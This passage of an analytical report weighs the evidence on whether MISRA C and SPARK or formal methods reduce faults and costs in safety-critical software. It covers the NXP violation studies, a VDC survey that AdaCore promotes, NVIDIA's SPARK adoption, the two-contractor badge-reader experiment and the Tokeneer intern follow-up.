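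The wording of the rules was also a problem. MISRA C:2004 dropped 15 rules and added 29, but Hatton found that many were still ambiguous, and he could set up only about 80% of the standard in the checking tools. A section of more than 12 pages on number conversions was meant to enforce one simple principle, that a conversion should not silently lose digits or change a sign. Under its rules, even setting a 32-bit number to 1.5 was a violation, although that conversion is safe. An earlier comparison by another author found that tools gave very different results on the 1998 rules.

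**Hatton's main worry was that fixing harmless violations could add faults.** Edward Adams of IBM had found in 1984 that about 15% of corrections to software introduced a new fault of similar severity. Suppose a thousand lines contain *f* real faults and *g* harmless violations, and each edit introduces a fault with probability *p*. If programmers correct everything, the code will end up with more faults than it started with whenever:

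**(f + g) × p > f**

With 8 real faults, 280 harmless violations and a 15% chance that each correction introduces a new fault, correcting every violation would leave about 43 faults instead of 8. Compliance with the 2004 rules would reduce faults only if fewer than about 1 edit in 36 introduced one. Boogerd and Moonen applied the same reasoning to the phone television driver. For 61 of the 72 rules, the hit rate was below 15%, so correcting those violations might have added more faults than it removed.

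The weak point in this argument is the 15%, which comes from repairs of real faults. Those repairs change what a program does, often in code that the programmer does not fully understand. Many MISRA corrections are mechanical, such as adding braces around the body of an `if` statement, and the rule requiring those braces was among the most frequently broken in both editions. If such edits went wrong 0.5% of the time, the 280 corrections of harmless violations would add 1.4 faults, and the 8 repairs of real faults, still at 15%, would add 1.2. The code would then have 2.6 faults instead of 8. Making all the corrections reduces the number of faults if fewer than about 1 in 41 corrections of harmless violations introduces one, and no one seems to have measured that rate.

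Programmers can also record a deviation instead of correcting a violation, and Hatton accepted that doing this carefully could recover some value from the standard. Hatton was not neutral, having proposed a smaller set of C rules, based on measured failures, in the same year. But *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, a message to a system safety mailing list, describes a similar result from an industrial trial of analysis tools. Far fewer than 1% of the tools' findings were critical, although the trial did not sort them by MISRA rule.

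### The reply from MISRA's defenders

Bagnara and colleagues, who build MISRA checking tools at BUGSENG, argue that these studies wrongly judge MISRA C as if it were a bug finder, by whether most warnings are real bugs. MISRA C is meant to prevent errors, and its guidelines tell a programmer to use a dangerous feature only if it is needed, it is safe, and a colleague can quickly see both. Under this view, a violation that causes no fault is still a failure if a reviewer needs ten minutes to find out that it is harmless.

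Bagnara and colleagues illustrate this with the rule against reading unset variables. An advanced analysis tool may be able to prove that a variable always receives a value somewhere inside nested loops and branches. But the people who maintain the code must also check that the value is right, which Bagnara and colleagues think should take no more than 30 seconds to a minute per variable. They therefore prefer a simpler check that rejects some correct code but guarantees that a person can follow the code it accepts.

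MISRA C also makes code easier to analyse, because it bans or limits features that analysers have trouble with, such as backward jumps and unrestricted pointer conversions. An analyser designed for compliant code can use rough approximations for those features and analyse the rest in more detail, which makes it faster and more precise. Comparing violations with past faults would not measure this benefit.

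The results for unset variables support part of this defence. The phone television driver had 15 violations of that rule, and about 4 were hits. The television component had 38, and none were hits. This doesn't show that reading unset variables is safe in television components, because a dangerous construct can stay in a program for years without anyone reporting a fault. Some of the 38 may have been false alarms, and others may have worked by luck, like the cockpit bell that rang because of leftover memory.

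But this defence does not support the commercial claims. If the purpose of MISRA C is easier review, its promoters should show that reviewers work faster or miss less on compliant code. If the purpose is better analysis, they should show that analysers give fewer false alarms. Bagnara and colleagues argue for both benefits without measuring either. A vendor that promises fewer over-runs also can't dismiss fault counts as irrelevant, because faults found late are a main cause of over-runs.

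Promoters and critics of MISRA C agree more than their tone suggests. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2019), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard*, say that the rules help most when a team adopts them at the start of a project, and that imposing them on proven code may be counterproductive if done badly. They also say, much as Hatton warns, that untrained developers change code by trial and error to silence the tool, which can lower the code's quality. In *New paper on MISRA C* (2018), Morgan, whose early notes became the standard, calls it "only a starting point" even with a good development process around it.

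### Code that never breaks the rules

The NXP studies could examine only the violations that programmers left in the code. A team that follows the rules from the start avoids the faults that the banned constructs would have caused. Researchers cannot count these avoided faults by studying violations, although preventing them is the main purpose of the standard.

Faults that programmers catch early also distort the results. Suppose programmers use a risky construct 100 times, get it wrong 20 times, and rewrite 18 of those mistakes before storing the code in the project's history. The history then contains 82 violations, of which 2 mark faults, a hit rate of 2.4%. Compared with a random rate of 17%, the rule looks useless, yet following it would have prevented 20 mistakes and saved the time spent correcting them. The history can also make a rule look better than it is. Programmers who avoid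 the construct must write something else, which may bring its own faults if it is longer or clumsier, and those faults don't appear in a history of code written without the rules.

The line-by-line method also missed some faults. If a programmer forgot to check an input, the fix may only add new lines, so no violation can be matched to it. Boogerd and Moonen think this matters little for MISRA C, because most of its rules concern single statements. They also counted every violation still in the code at the end as harmless, although some may have marked undiscovered faults. Both limitations make the rules look slightly worse at predicting faults than they are.

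The evidence also has a gap for rules that nobody broke, which were 69 of the 141 in the phone television driver and 53 in the television component. Perhaps any competent C programmer avoids those constructs, so the rules take no extra effort to follow and add nothing. Or perhaps they prevent serious mistakes by programmers less skilled than NXP's.

The studies are good evidence that the number of MISRA C violations in existing code is a poor measure of its reliability, which undermines the ratio used in the Toyota trial. They also give a manager with old code a reason to correct selected violations instead of all of them. They provide little evidence on how MISRA C affects a new project that uses it from the first day, which is what buyers care about.

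### Later research

No study from 2020 to 2026 appears to have repeated the NXP tests on MISRA C, even though the standard has changed a great deal. CodeSecure's *How to Avoid Common Pitfalls in MISRA Compliance* credits the 2012 edition with removing many of the earlier inconsistencies. CodeSecure is a tool vendor, but the 2012 edition does label each rule as decidable or undecidable and give fuller reasons and examples. Hatton's ratios may therefore make the current edition look worse than it is. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (2021) sorts the guidelines by the reasons behind them, so researchers could test the rules aimed at faults separately from those aimed at readability.

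The closest recent work is on compiler warnings, which, like MISRA C rules, flag legal but risky code. Johansson and Holmberg's thesis, *The Impact of Compiler Warnings on Code Quality in C++ Projects* (2023), analysed 127 C++ projects and found a correlation between stricter warning settings and code quality. The published version, which has the same title, sorts the projects into five groups by the warnings they switch on and compares them on five measures, including bugs, vulnerabilities and technical debt. All five measures come from SonarCloud, which is itself a tool that checks source code. The correlation shows that SonarCloud finds fewer problems in projects with stricter warnings, which might be true even if their programs failed just as often.

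## Savings reported in surveys and by customers

Few companies let researchers study a program's history. A survey needs only people willing to answer questions, so it can cover many more projects, including those whose engineers never published anything. However, most survey answers are estimates.

On 30 July 2026, AdaCore (2026) announced that memory-safe languages were associated with savings of up to 60% on patches and defect repairs over seven years. Memory-safe languages, which in the announcement meant Ada, SPARK and Rust, stop programs from reading or writing the wrong parts of memory.

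### The source of the 60% figure

For *Memory-Safe Languages Offer Protection for Devices and TCO*, Rommel and Mandell (2026) surveyed more than 500 engineers, development managers and other decision makers who work on software inside devices such as cars, aircraft and medical equipment. Rommel and Mandell, who work for the market research firm VDC Strategy, asked about costs, schedules, choice of language and trust in AI-generated code.

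AdaCore calls the research independent, and the report names no sponsor. But AdaCore distributes the report, and when it was released, Elektor's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* quoted an AdaCore executive alongside Rommel. In *Consulting Services*, VDC Research offers technology vendors content for their marketing campaigns. AdaCore has probably paid VDC for something, though perhaps not for the survey itself.

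Nobody measured the savings. VDC grouped respondents by the language of their current project and took the median of their answers to four questions: how many defects customers report each year, how many patches they need, and how many hours each defect and each patch takes. It then calculated the cost:

**seven-year cost = 7 × $65 × (defects × hours per defect + patches × hours per patch)**

VDC used the same hourly labour cost of $65 and the same seven years for every language. The last two columns below are calculated from VDC's costs.

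| Language | Defects a year | Hours per defect | Patches a year | Hours per patch | Seven-year cost | Saving against C | Saving against C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | $30,030 | 76% | 72% |
| Ada | 6 | 15 | 4 | 12 | $62,790 | 51% | 42% |
| Python | 6 | 20 | 5 | 20 | $100,100 | 21% | 7% |
| Rust | 9 | 12 | 5 | 25 | $106,015 | 17% | 1% |
| C++ | 8 | 17 | 5 | 20 | $107,380 | 16% | – |
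| C | 9 | 20 | 5 | 20 | $127,400 | – | none |

No pair of languages in the table gives a saving of 60%. The number may come from a row where VDC shows how much more each language costs than Ada: 59% more for Python, 69% for Rust and 71% for C++. If so, someone misread the row, because when C++ costs $171 for every $100 spent on Ada, using Ada saves 71 ÷ 171, or 42%. VDC may instead have compared the average of Ada and SPARK with the average of C and C++, which does give 60%. Adding Rust to the first group would lower the saving to 44%.

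AdaCore's wording also varies between "up to 60 percent", a maximum, in its announcement and "60% or more", a minimum, in *Memory-Safe Languages Offer Protection for Devices and TCO*, the web page that offers the report. A reader can't tell from either phrase that a company moving from C++ to Rust would save 1% by the same calculation.

Readers also can't tell from "up to 60%" that the amounts are small. The largest saving in the table, from using SPARK instead of C, is $97,370 per project over seven years. That is less than 5% of the $2.1 million that the average C project cost to develop in an earlier VDC survey.

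Most of the saving comes from faster repairs rather than fewer defects. If SPARK users needed as many hours per repair as C users, having fewer defects and patches would save them only 29%. SPARK's median of five hours per defect is surprisingly low for critical software, where a small correction can mean repeating tests and paperwork. If the median were 15 hours, as for Ada, the saving against C would fall from 76% to 55%.

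### How few people may stand behind a percentage

Rommel and Mandell do not say how many of the 500 respondents used SPARK or Ada, but the Ada group in the earlier survey was probably small. That survey, reported in Rommel's *Controlling Costs with Software Language Choice* (2018), which VDC licensed AdaCore to distribute, had more than 700 respondents. Of the Ada projects, 18.8% were ahead of schedule, 68.8% on schedule and 12.5% behind. These are the percentages that 3, 11 and 2 projects out of 16 would give, though the total could also have been a multiple of 16, such as 32.

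Small groups of respondents would help explain the schedule results of 2026. Rommel and Mandell report that 69% of Ada projects and 15% of C projects were ahead of schedule, compared with 19% and 13% in 2018. A different set of respondents is a more likely explanation for Ada's rise than a sudden improvement in a language from the 1980s. For SPARK the share was 80%, the best in the survey. That could be four projects out of five, in which case the 95% interval runs from 28% to 99%.

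The two surveys also differ on defects. In 2018 Rommel compared projects in the same industry or with the same type of processor, and found that defect rates and repair costs were fairly consistent between them in most languages, except Java and C#. The 2026 table groups projects only by language, so a difference between aircraft makers and consumer device makers, for example, would show up as a difference between Ada and C++.

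The same problem affects the claim that projects in memory-safe languages cost two to four times less to develop. Respondents estimated the cost of their own projects, and VDC compared the medians without adjusting for product size.

### NVIDIA's adoption of SPARK

The chip maker NVIDIA is AdaCore's best-known recent customer for SPARK. In February 2019, Sundaram wrote in *Maximum Security Vision*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that the benefits of Ada and SPARK could mean "nearly 40 percent cost and time savings" in industries like aerospace and automotive. AdaCore's *Joining forces to meet the toughest safety and security demands* repeats the sentence.

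Both pages credit the figure to VDC, not to NVIDIA's own work. The closest match in Rommel's 2018 paper is a 38% saving that VDC's cost calculator predicted for one hypothetical aerospace project with 5,000 units and an ARM processor. For a comparable automotive project, the largest predicted saving was 7%. The calculator compared the development costs of Ada and C, so it did not estimate what SPARK's proofs would save.

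VDC's averages show how such a number can arise without any difference in quality. The average Ada project lasted 12.2 months and the average C project 17.7. An Ada engineer cost $85,000 a year and a C engineer $95,000. For teams of equal size, those two differences give a saving of:

**1 − (12.2 ÷ 17.7) × (85 ÷ 95) ≈ 38%**

The match with the aerospace figure may be a coincidence, since the calculator also used data on the industry and the processor. A project can also be short because the product is small, and choosing Ada would not make a large product smaller.

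NVIDIA's own experience appears in AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study that the two companies published in November 2022, according to AdaCore's *NVIDIA Security Team* (2022). In late 2018 a small team at NVIDIA spent three months converting two security programs from C to SPARK. One was the root of trust, the first code that other processors rely on, and the other resized protected regions of memory. The results differ in how well anyone checked them:

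| Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|
| The team converted nearly all the code in three months | Trial outcome, without program sizes or hours |
| Developers trained in SPARK rose from 5 in 2018 to over 50 in 2022 | Count |
| SPARK code ran as fast as C and was no larger | One engineer's comparison of equivalent modules |
| Gains in security and verification offset the cost of learning SPARK | Trial team's judgment |
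| Development did not take twice as long as in C | One manager's judgment, against the manager's own earlier guess |
| Customers needed to review less | One engineer's judgment |

Only the third row compares SPARK with C on the same task, and it measures speed and size, not defects or cost. When AdaCore asked NVIDIA's managers to quantify the benefits, they cited guarantees and greater confidence. One said that about 70% of common vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. That figure refers to the kinds of mistake the language prevents, and NVIDIA did not publish how many such mistakes its C code had contained.

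Chapman warned against converting finished code, and the project he described failed, but in the trial NVIDIA's team converted two programs quickly. However, NVIDIA could choose its targets. According to the case study, the company mostly uses SPARK for small, isolated pieces of code where security matters most, and the manager who found the schedule impact minor made the same qualification. An engineer who later became an advocate called his first attempts at harder proofs "disastrous".

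NVIDIA's spending on SPARK is better evidence than its quoted statements. The company trained ten times as many developers after the trial. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025) reports that it was also preparing to publish a process for using the languages in cars. NVIDIA probably wouldn't have kept expanding its use of SPARK for over six years if its engineers thought it wasted their time. Still, 50 developers were a tiny part of its workforce of more than 25,000, so the expansion doesn't show that SPARK would be worth using for the rest of NVIDIA's software.

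Other customer accounts contain even fewer details that can be checked. AdaCore's *Disruptive Technology for Military-Grade Software* lists five users in defence, medicine and other fields. One of them, the medical company Hillrom, had fewer problems during integration and maintenance, but AdaCore does not say how many fewer.

### The 2009 survey of formal methods

The broadest survey of industrial experience is older and was not done by a tool vendor. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, collected questionnaires on 54 projects that had used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software or hardware. SPARK was only one of many such techniques. Woodcock's team also tested Tokeneer.

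Woodcock and colleagues found the projects through published papers, mailing lists and personal contacts, and called the result "a highly biased sample". People who had worked on the projects answered for 48 of them. The researchers filled in the other six questionnaires themselves from published accounts. They asked whether formal methods had improved or worsened each project's duration, cost and quality:

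| Effect on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Cost | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

About five projects, or 10%, gave a view on cost. Two were cheaper and three more expensive. If every project in the last column in fact saved or lost money but its staff didn't know which, the true share of cheaper projects could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. The equivalent range for time is 30% to 90%, so the three-to-one majority for shorter projects is suggestive at best.

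The result for quality is much clearer, but few respondents had measured it. The most common explanation, given by 36%, was that the method had detected faults. Testing also detects faults, so this does not show that the finished product had fewer. One respondent estimated that design had taken about 10% more effort than usual and that maintenance costs had presumably fallen drastically, but admitted that the maintenance estimate was based on assumed fault rates for ordinary software.

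The paper's one measured comparison concerned a chip. The British company Inmos designed a processor's arithmetic unit with formal methods while another team worked on it conventionally. The formal design was finished at least three months sooner, and each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million.

Two driverless train projects in France also recorded their effort. Engineers proved the software for line 14 of the Paris Métro and, later, for a shuttle at Roissy airport using B, a method that derives code from a specification in proven steps:

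| | Paris Métro line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing an engineer's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

In both projects an engineer completed about 315 proofs a month. The second project needed less effort because the tool completed more of the proofs automatically. These are measured costs, but they cover only part of the work, and nobody built either system without proofs for comparison.

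### Why current users overstate the average benefit

Of the respondents who gave an opinion, 94% agreed that using formal methods had been a success, and none disagreed. Woodcock and colleagues expected this, because people who saw no value in the methods were less likely to be in the sample.

**A survey of satisfied users can mislead even if every answer is honest.** Suppose 100 companies try a method that cuts costs by 30% at half of them and raises costs by 30% at the other half. The average saving is zero. If 45 of the companies that saved money keep using the method, but only 10 of those that lost money do, a survey of current users will find this average saving:

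**(45 × 30% − 10 × 30%) ÷ 55 ≈ 19%**

VDC's survey has the same problem, though less obviously. It classified projects by their current language, so a company that tried SPARK, struggled and returned to C would count as a C user, and its troubles would make C look worse.

Some bias may lower the reported savings. Regulators or customers require formal methods on certain projects, as the Ministry of Defence did on SHOLIS, and those teams cannot drop the method if it is too expensive. Their projects may also be harder than most. Neither survey separated these teams from those that chose the method, so the size of this effect is unknown.

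Surveys still provide evidence that the project papers do not. The 54 projects covered transport, finance, defence, telecommunications and several other fields, and most respondents had done the work themselves. Many could not say how a method had affected their costs, probably because their companies had never measured it.

### The Huang review, cost and team skill

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023, revised January 2026) covers a narrower group. It includes only systems that have a mathematical proof of stated properties and that people could use, based on either availability on the web or strong evidence of several users in production. It therefore excludes projects that gave up on proof or never delivered. A questionnaire brought in 20 systems, of which 10 were relevant, and literature searches supplied most of the rest.

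The review shows that formal verification is feasible for compilers, operating systems, aircraft, railways and cryptography. Its main table lists 32 systems and gives the effort for 24 of them, but the figures are hard to compare. The 19 person-years listed for SHOLIS cover the whole project, of which the proofs took about 1.2 person-years (6.5%). Dividing lines of code by effort gives about 320 lines per person-year for seL4, an operating system kernel, and 70,000 for Microsoft's Hyper-V. This 200-fold gap must partly reflect how much of each program the engineers proved, and how thoroughly.

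The table lists 250,000 lines and more than 50 person-years for iFACTS, the air traffic control system for which Altran published no productivity figure. Assuming 203 working days a year, which fits Praxis's figures for SHOLIS, the project produced at most 25 lines per person per day. If the 50 person-years cover only part of the work, the true rate was lower. A rate of 25 lines is within Hall's claim of up to about 30 a day, but below the 38 reported for Tokeneer.

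Huang and colleagues asked what qualifications and extra cost verification requires, but they write that definitive answers are beyond the scope of their survey. Their table doesn't include teams' experience or an unverified counterpart for any system. For commercial systems, they often had to rely on documents or interviews from the people who built them. The survey broadens the evidence on formal verification as a whole but adds no new SPARK cases, because the three in its table (SHOLIS, the C-130J and iFACTS) are already familiar.

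The 2009 survey has better data on skill. Half of the respondents said their teams had considerable experience with the techniques, and only 8% said nobody on their team had used them before. Savings and quality gains from experienced teams are weak evidence of what beginners would achieve.

*Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) describes trials in 2016 and 2017 at the French defence and electronics company Thales, in which engineers who had never used formal methods proved several pieces of code free of run-time errors, and some of it correct against a fuller specification. One team had two days of training and 20 days of consulting, while the other taught itself with only online support. The paper's co-authors included staff from AdaCore and Altran. The engineers already knew Ada, which most C programmers would have to learn first. The trials are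 good evidence that an Ada team can learn to use SPARK with modest outside help, but the figures for training and consulting don't include the engineers' own time.

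## Experiments that had a comparison group

A buyer cannot learn from surveys and customer accounts how the same job would have gone without the method. The direct way to find out is to have the job done twice, once with the method and once without. Few people have tried this because it is expensive, and those who have were testing formal methods in general rather than SPARK or MISRA C.

### Two contractors and one badge reader

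*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes the most complete comparison. A customer for high-assurance software, evidently the NSA, where Widmaier worked, hired two companies to write the same small C++ program to control a gate at the entrance to a restricted building. A visitor swipes a card and types a four-digit PIN, the program checks both against a database, and a guard at a console can override the gate.

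The customer wanted at least 99% of transactions to pass without a critical failure, such as the program hanging, refusing a valid visitor or admitting an invalid one. Both companies received the same specification, generous budget and deadline, and both could question the customer as often as they liked. The customer had also planted two faults in the specification to see whether either method would expose them.

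One company followed a conventional step-by-step process and had reached Level 4 of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well an organisation controls its software work. Its seven-person team consisted of an entry-level engineer, three senior engineers, a process engineer, a quality engineer and a manager. The other company used Specware, a Kestrel Institute tool that generates code from mathematical specifications and supports proofs about them. Two computer scientists did all its technical work, and a manager handled the contract.

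| Hours spent on | Conventional team | Formal team |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 83 | 178 |
| Design | 211 | 52 |
| Implementation | 47 | 283 |
| Integration and test | 36 | 36 |
| Management | 385 | 8 |
| Total | 762 | 557 |

The conventional team called the specification one of the best it had seen, spent little time analysing it and missed both planted faults. It then gave the design to its junior engineer, with modelling tools the company had never used. When the junior engineer got stuck, senior staff stepped in to get the project back on schedule. Widmaier and colleagues judged that by then the team was working somewhere between Level 1 and Level 2. The team ran 16 test cases and delivered 296 lines of code, which it declared "100% reliable".

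The formal team spent more than twice as long on the requirements and found gaps and contradictions in them. The rules of the experiment barred the customer from telling the other company about them. The team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language it knew well, and converted it automatically to Specware. A bug in Specware's code generator then took up so much time that the team abandoned the proofs. It ran 30 test cases and delivered 398 lines of code, which it assumed to be a correct and complete implementation.

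The University of Maryland tested both programs. Its engineers identified 88 operations that users might perform, some so rare that they would almost never happen and one that made up 38% of all use. They ran 200 tests on each of the 35 commonest operations, 7,000 in all, and measured these reliabilities:

| | Conventional team | Formal team | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions without a critical failure | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

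Both companies nevertheless said they had met their contracts, which their own tests could not have justified. By the formula used for Tokeneer, a developer needs about 230 runs without a failure to claim a reliability of 0.99 with 90% confidence. At the same confidence, 16 such runs support only 0.87, and 30 support 0.93.

If the two teams had tested typical transactions and checked the results correctly, they would almost certainly have found failures. A program with a reliability of 0.56 has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of completing 16 random transactions without a failure. Their tests may not have been typical, or they may have checked the results against the same misunderstandings that had gone into the code. If the specification was wrong, for example, a program that followed it would pass tests written from it.

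### What 0.56 and 0.77 measure

The Maryland engineers based their tests on a specification with the planted faults removed, so a program that did exactly what the original document said would fail some tests. The formal team found two errors, apparently the planted faults, while reviewing the requirements, but did not record or remove them. Widmaier and colleagues estimate that its program would have reached 0.98 if the team had done so. Nearly all of the program's failures therefore came from the specification and poor record-keeping, and very few from mistakes in turning mathematics into code.

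A low reliability also need not mean many faults. To calculate it, testers weight each operation by how often people use it:

**reliability = sum of (share of use × share of tests passed)**

If the operation that makes up 38% of use always failed and everything else worked, the reliability would be 0.62. The conventional program's reliability of 0.56 could therefore come from two or three faults, and the gap between the two programs could come from a single fault. Neither program has a published fault count, so the 0.56 and 0.77 can't be compared with the defect densities of other projects.

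Widmaier and colleagues credit the formal team's better result to its work on requirements. This is plausible, because the team abandoned its proofs, so they cannot have contributed. It also fits SHOLIS, where the faults that took the least effort to find were in the specification. Barnes, who led the Tokeneer team, writes that many benefits of formal notations come before anyone applies a checking tool, because writing in the notation forces an author to think through every case. A company might get some of the same benefit by doubling the time it spends on requirements in English, but the experiment had no third team to test this.

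### One team for each method

The 7,000 tests measured the two programs fairly precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about the two methods, because only one team used each method. The companies differed in their people, management and familiarity with their tools as well as in their use of mathematics. Even if the method made no difference, one program would still have done better than the other, and half the time it would have been the formally developed one.

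More teams would reduce the role of luck. Suppose an experimenter assigns teams to two methods at random, with *n* teams for each, and every formal team does better than every conventional one. If the method has no effect, the probability of that happening is:

**1 ÷ C(2n, n)**

Here C(2n, n) counts the ways to choose the formal teams. The probability is 1/2 with one team per method, 1/6 with two, 1/20 with three and 1/70 with four. So even a perfect result needs three teams per method to reach the usual 5% threshold, and a less clear-cut result needs many more.

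A single team's result can disprove a general claim. The experiment showed that neither a Level 4 certificate nor the use of formal methods guarantees a working program, even a very small one. It also showed that two professional companies could each be badly wrong about the quality of what they had delivered, which is a good reason to distrust any developer's reliability claim that comes without a description of the testing. Widmaier and colleagues drew the same lesson, and added that the best method might combine formal analysis of requirements with conventional management and documentation.

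### A poor baseline for Tokeneer

Barnes and colleagues cite this experiment for Praxis's lower cost per line, using the journal version, *Producing reliable software* (Smidts, Huang and Widmaier, 2002). It was a natural choice because both projects built an access-control system for the same kind of customer, Widmaier co-wrote the papers on both, and SPRE, which tested Tokeneer, had reviewed the Maryland test models.

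Assuming eight-hour days, the two contractors' rates were:

| | Conventional team | Formal team |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days | 95 | 70 |
| Lines per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Lines per day, leaving out management | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Tokeneer's 38 lines a day is 12 times the conventional team's rate and nearly 7 times the formal team's, but these ratios mean little.

Both contractors ran out of time or money and delivered programs that failed constantly, and nobody knows how many more hours a working version would have taken. The productivity ratio therefore depends on when the hours stop being counted. If the conventional team had needed another 762 hours to reach 0.99 reliability, its rate would have been half as high and Tokeneer would look 24 times as productive.

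The programs were also tiny. Tokeneer's core had about 34 times as many lines as the conventional team's program. That team spent half its hours on management, and Widmaier and colleagues suspect that it had not scaled down its Level 4 procedures for such a small job. A larger project would have spread those hours over many more lines. Excluding management hours, the conventional team was slightly faster than the formal one, so the formal team's apparent productivity advantage depends entirely on the conventional team's management hours.

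Line counts are also a weak measure here because they depend on how concisely a team writes. An independent estimator had expected the job to take 800 to 1,000 lines of C++, and both teams wrote less than half of that. A team that did the same job in 900 lines and the same 762 hours would have scored 9 lines a day instead of 3. Praxis's engineers also wrote in a different language, with tools they had used for years, while the conventional team was learning its modelling tools during the project.

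The NSA's average of seven to eight lines a day has faults too, but it is a better baseline than either contractor because it comes from more than one project, and presumably from programs that the agency accepted.

### Students who chose formal methods

Experiments with students can include more teams than a customer could pay for. In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson reported a trial in which 20 teams of undergraduates wrote a program to schedule elevators. One group of teams first specified the program in first-order logic, a mathematical language for stating what must be true, and the other group used no formal analysis. The formal group's programs were far more correct.

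Sobel and Clarkson compared students who had volunteered for extra teaching in formal methods with students who had not, rather than assigning students to the groups at random. Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy criticised the design in 2003, partly for this reason. Volunteers for a demanding course may be more able or enthusiastic than their classmates, and the course itself gave them extra practice in reasoning about programs.

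A made-up example shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose strong teams always produce a correct program and other teams do so 30% of the time, whatever method they use. If 80% of the volunteer teams are strong, compared with 30% of the non-volunteer teams, then 86% of the volunteers' programs will be correct, compared with 51% of the others. The method would look excellent even though it had no effect. Comparing the students' earlier grades would reveal a difference in ability but might miss a difference in enthusiasm.

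The trial still improves on the two-contractor experiment in one respect, because with 20 teams a single muddled project could not decide the result. It is reasonable evidence that students who want to learn formal specification, and are taught it, write better small programs than students who do neither. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if an employer required everyone to use the method. Like the contractors' experiment, it tested formal specification, not a restricted programming language.

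### The NSA's interns

For SPARK, the main direct evidence on people outside Praxis comes from a follow-up to Tokeneer. In 2006, Barnes and colleagues asked whether anyone other than Praxis's professionals could follow the process. They said they had already tried it with student interns, but left the results for "another time".

Thomas (2017), in *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'*, gives the fullest account. Praxis's productivity startled the NSA, which wondered whether the only reason for it was an expert team that knew its tools. The NSA gave the Tokeneer software to three students, two undergraduates in mathematics and computer science and one graduate student in computer science. None had used Z, and only one had any experience of SPARK. They had twelve weeks, in the summer of 2004 according to Chapman.

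Their training was short:

| Subject | Days |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing Z | 3 to 4 |
| The Tokeneer ID station | 3 |
| Ada | 2 |
| SPARK and its tools | 4 to 5 |
| Total | 12 to 14 |

After that they had textbooks, manuals and email support from Praxis. Their first task was to make the software work with real devices instead of simulated ones, with help from SPRE. They then added a keypad and a password check, following the whole Praxis method. They updated the requirements, the Z specification, the Z design and the SPARK code with its contracts, ran the proof tools and tested the result. Thomas reports that nobody found any defects in their work.

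Jones and Thomas mention two interns, although Thomas co-wrote that paper as well. Three is probably right, because the lecture describes each student's background. The first task may also explain reports that the NSA deployed Tokeneer in 2004, since the students were trying to connect it to real equipment that summer.

The exercise shows that bright students can learn enough Z and SPARK in under three weeks to extend a well-documented program. This is surprising given Praxis's own experience. Its formal specification courses took five days, including a day of discrete mathematics. Jones and Thomas write that these courses taught graduates to read a specification, but that writing good Z took longer and required experienced colleagues nearby. The students had less classroom time and only email for help.

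However, the students could copy existing patterns, because Praxis had already divided the system into modules, written the specification and settled the style of the contracts. The new feature was also familiar, because the NSA's original Tokeneer had used a password, which Praxis had left out. The exercise did not test the harder skill of planning a new system in Z and SPARK.

The absence of defects is weak evidence because Thomas does not say who looked for them or for how long. Praxis's core had also passed the SPARK tools' checks, and people later found five defects in it.

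The exercise has no cost figure either. Three students working for twelve weeks come to about 180 person-days, or 69% of the 260 that Praxis spent on the whole station. Some of the students' time went on training and hardware, and without a count of the lines they changed, their speed can't be judged. The exercise also has no comparison group, because the NSA didn't give the same task to three similar students using ordinary Ada, though doing so would have been cheap.

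Accounts differ on how easily others could learn the method. Croxford quotes Randolph Johnson of the NSA on its "reasonable learning curve" and concludes that people can learn it quickly. Barnes and colleagues, who include Johnson, wrote in the same year that many organisations find the curve steep and need good training, continuing mentoring and a commitment to improve. Both may be right, because three interns can change their habits more easily than a company buying the method can change its procedures, staff and contracts.

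### The same engineers with and without SPARK

Tokeneer included a small internal comparison between its SPARK core and its support software, which was written in ordinary Ada. Other researchers examined both parts with the analysis tool CodePeer, and Barnes reported that the most significant errors were in the support software. The same people wrote both parts, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain this result.

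The effort figures also allow a rough comparison between the core and the support software. Praxis published a rate of 88 lines a day for the support software, counting only the days spent writing and integrating it. Counting the equivalent work on the core, which was specification, design, coding and proof, gives 68 lines a day. If all the management, requirements, testing and acceptance work is also assigned to the core, its rate falls to 46. A line of the core therefore took between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much effort as a line of ordinary Ada written by the same engineers. This is a much fairer baseline than the two contractors, and it suggests that the method took more effort per line before delivery.

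Later repairs might have reversed that, but the station had no users to report faults, so nobody knows what the support software's errors would have cost. The two parts also did different jobs, and the customer was not judging the support software's quality, so the engineers had less reason to polish it. Earlier static analysis also gave the core an advantage, as it had for the SPARK code on the C-130J. Barnes calls the result a "fair indication" that the process produced better software, and without a count of the errors it supports little more than that.

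There appears to be no published trial in which several teams built the same program with and without SPARK, or with and without MISRA C. The effort required may be one reason. Three teams for each method, building something as small as the badge reader and taking as long as the two contractors did on average, would need about 500 person-days. That is nearly twice the effort Praxis put into Tokeneer, for programs of a few hundred lines.

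## Selection, missing baselines and team skill across the cases

Without a trial in which several teams build the same program with and without SPARK or MISRA C, each figure could have another explanation. The table gives the strongest one for each of the main cases.

| Claim | Who measured it | Comparison | Team | Scrutiny after delivery | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeneer: 38 lines a day, zero defects | Praxis, with tests by SPRE | NSA average of 7 to 8 lines | Three Praxis specialists | Public code, five defects by 2011 | Small, familiar job with no users |
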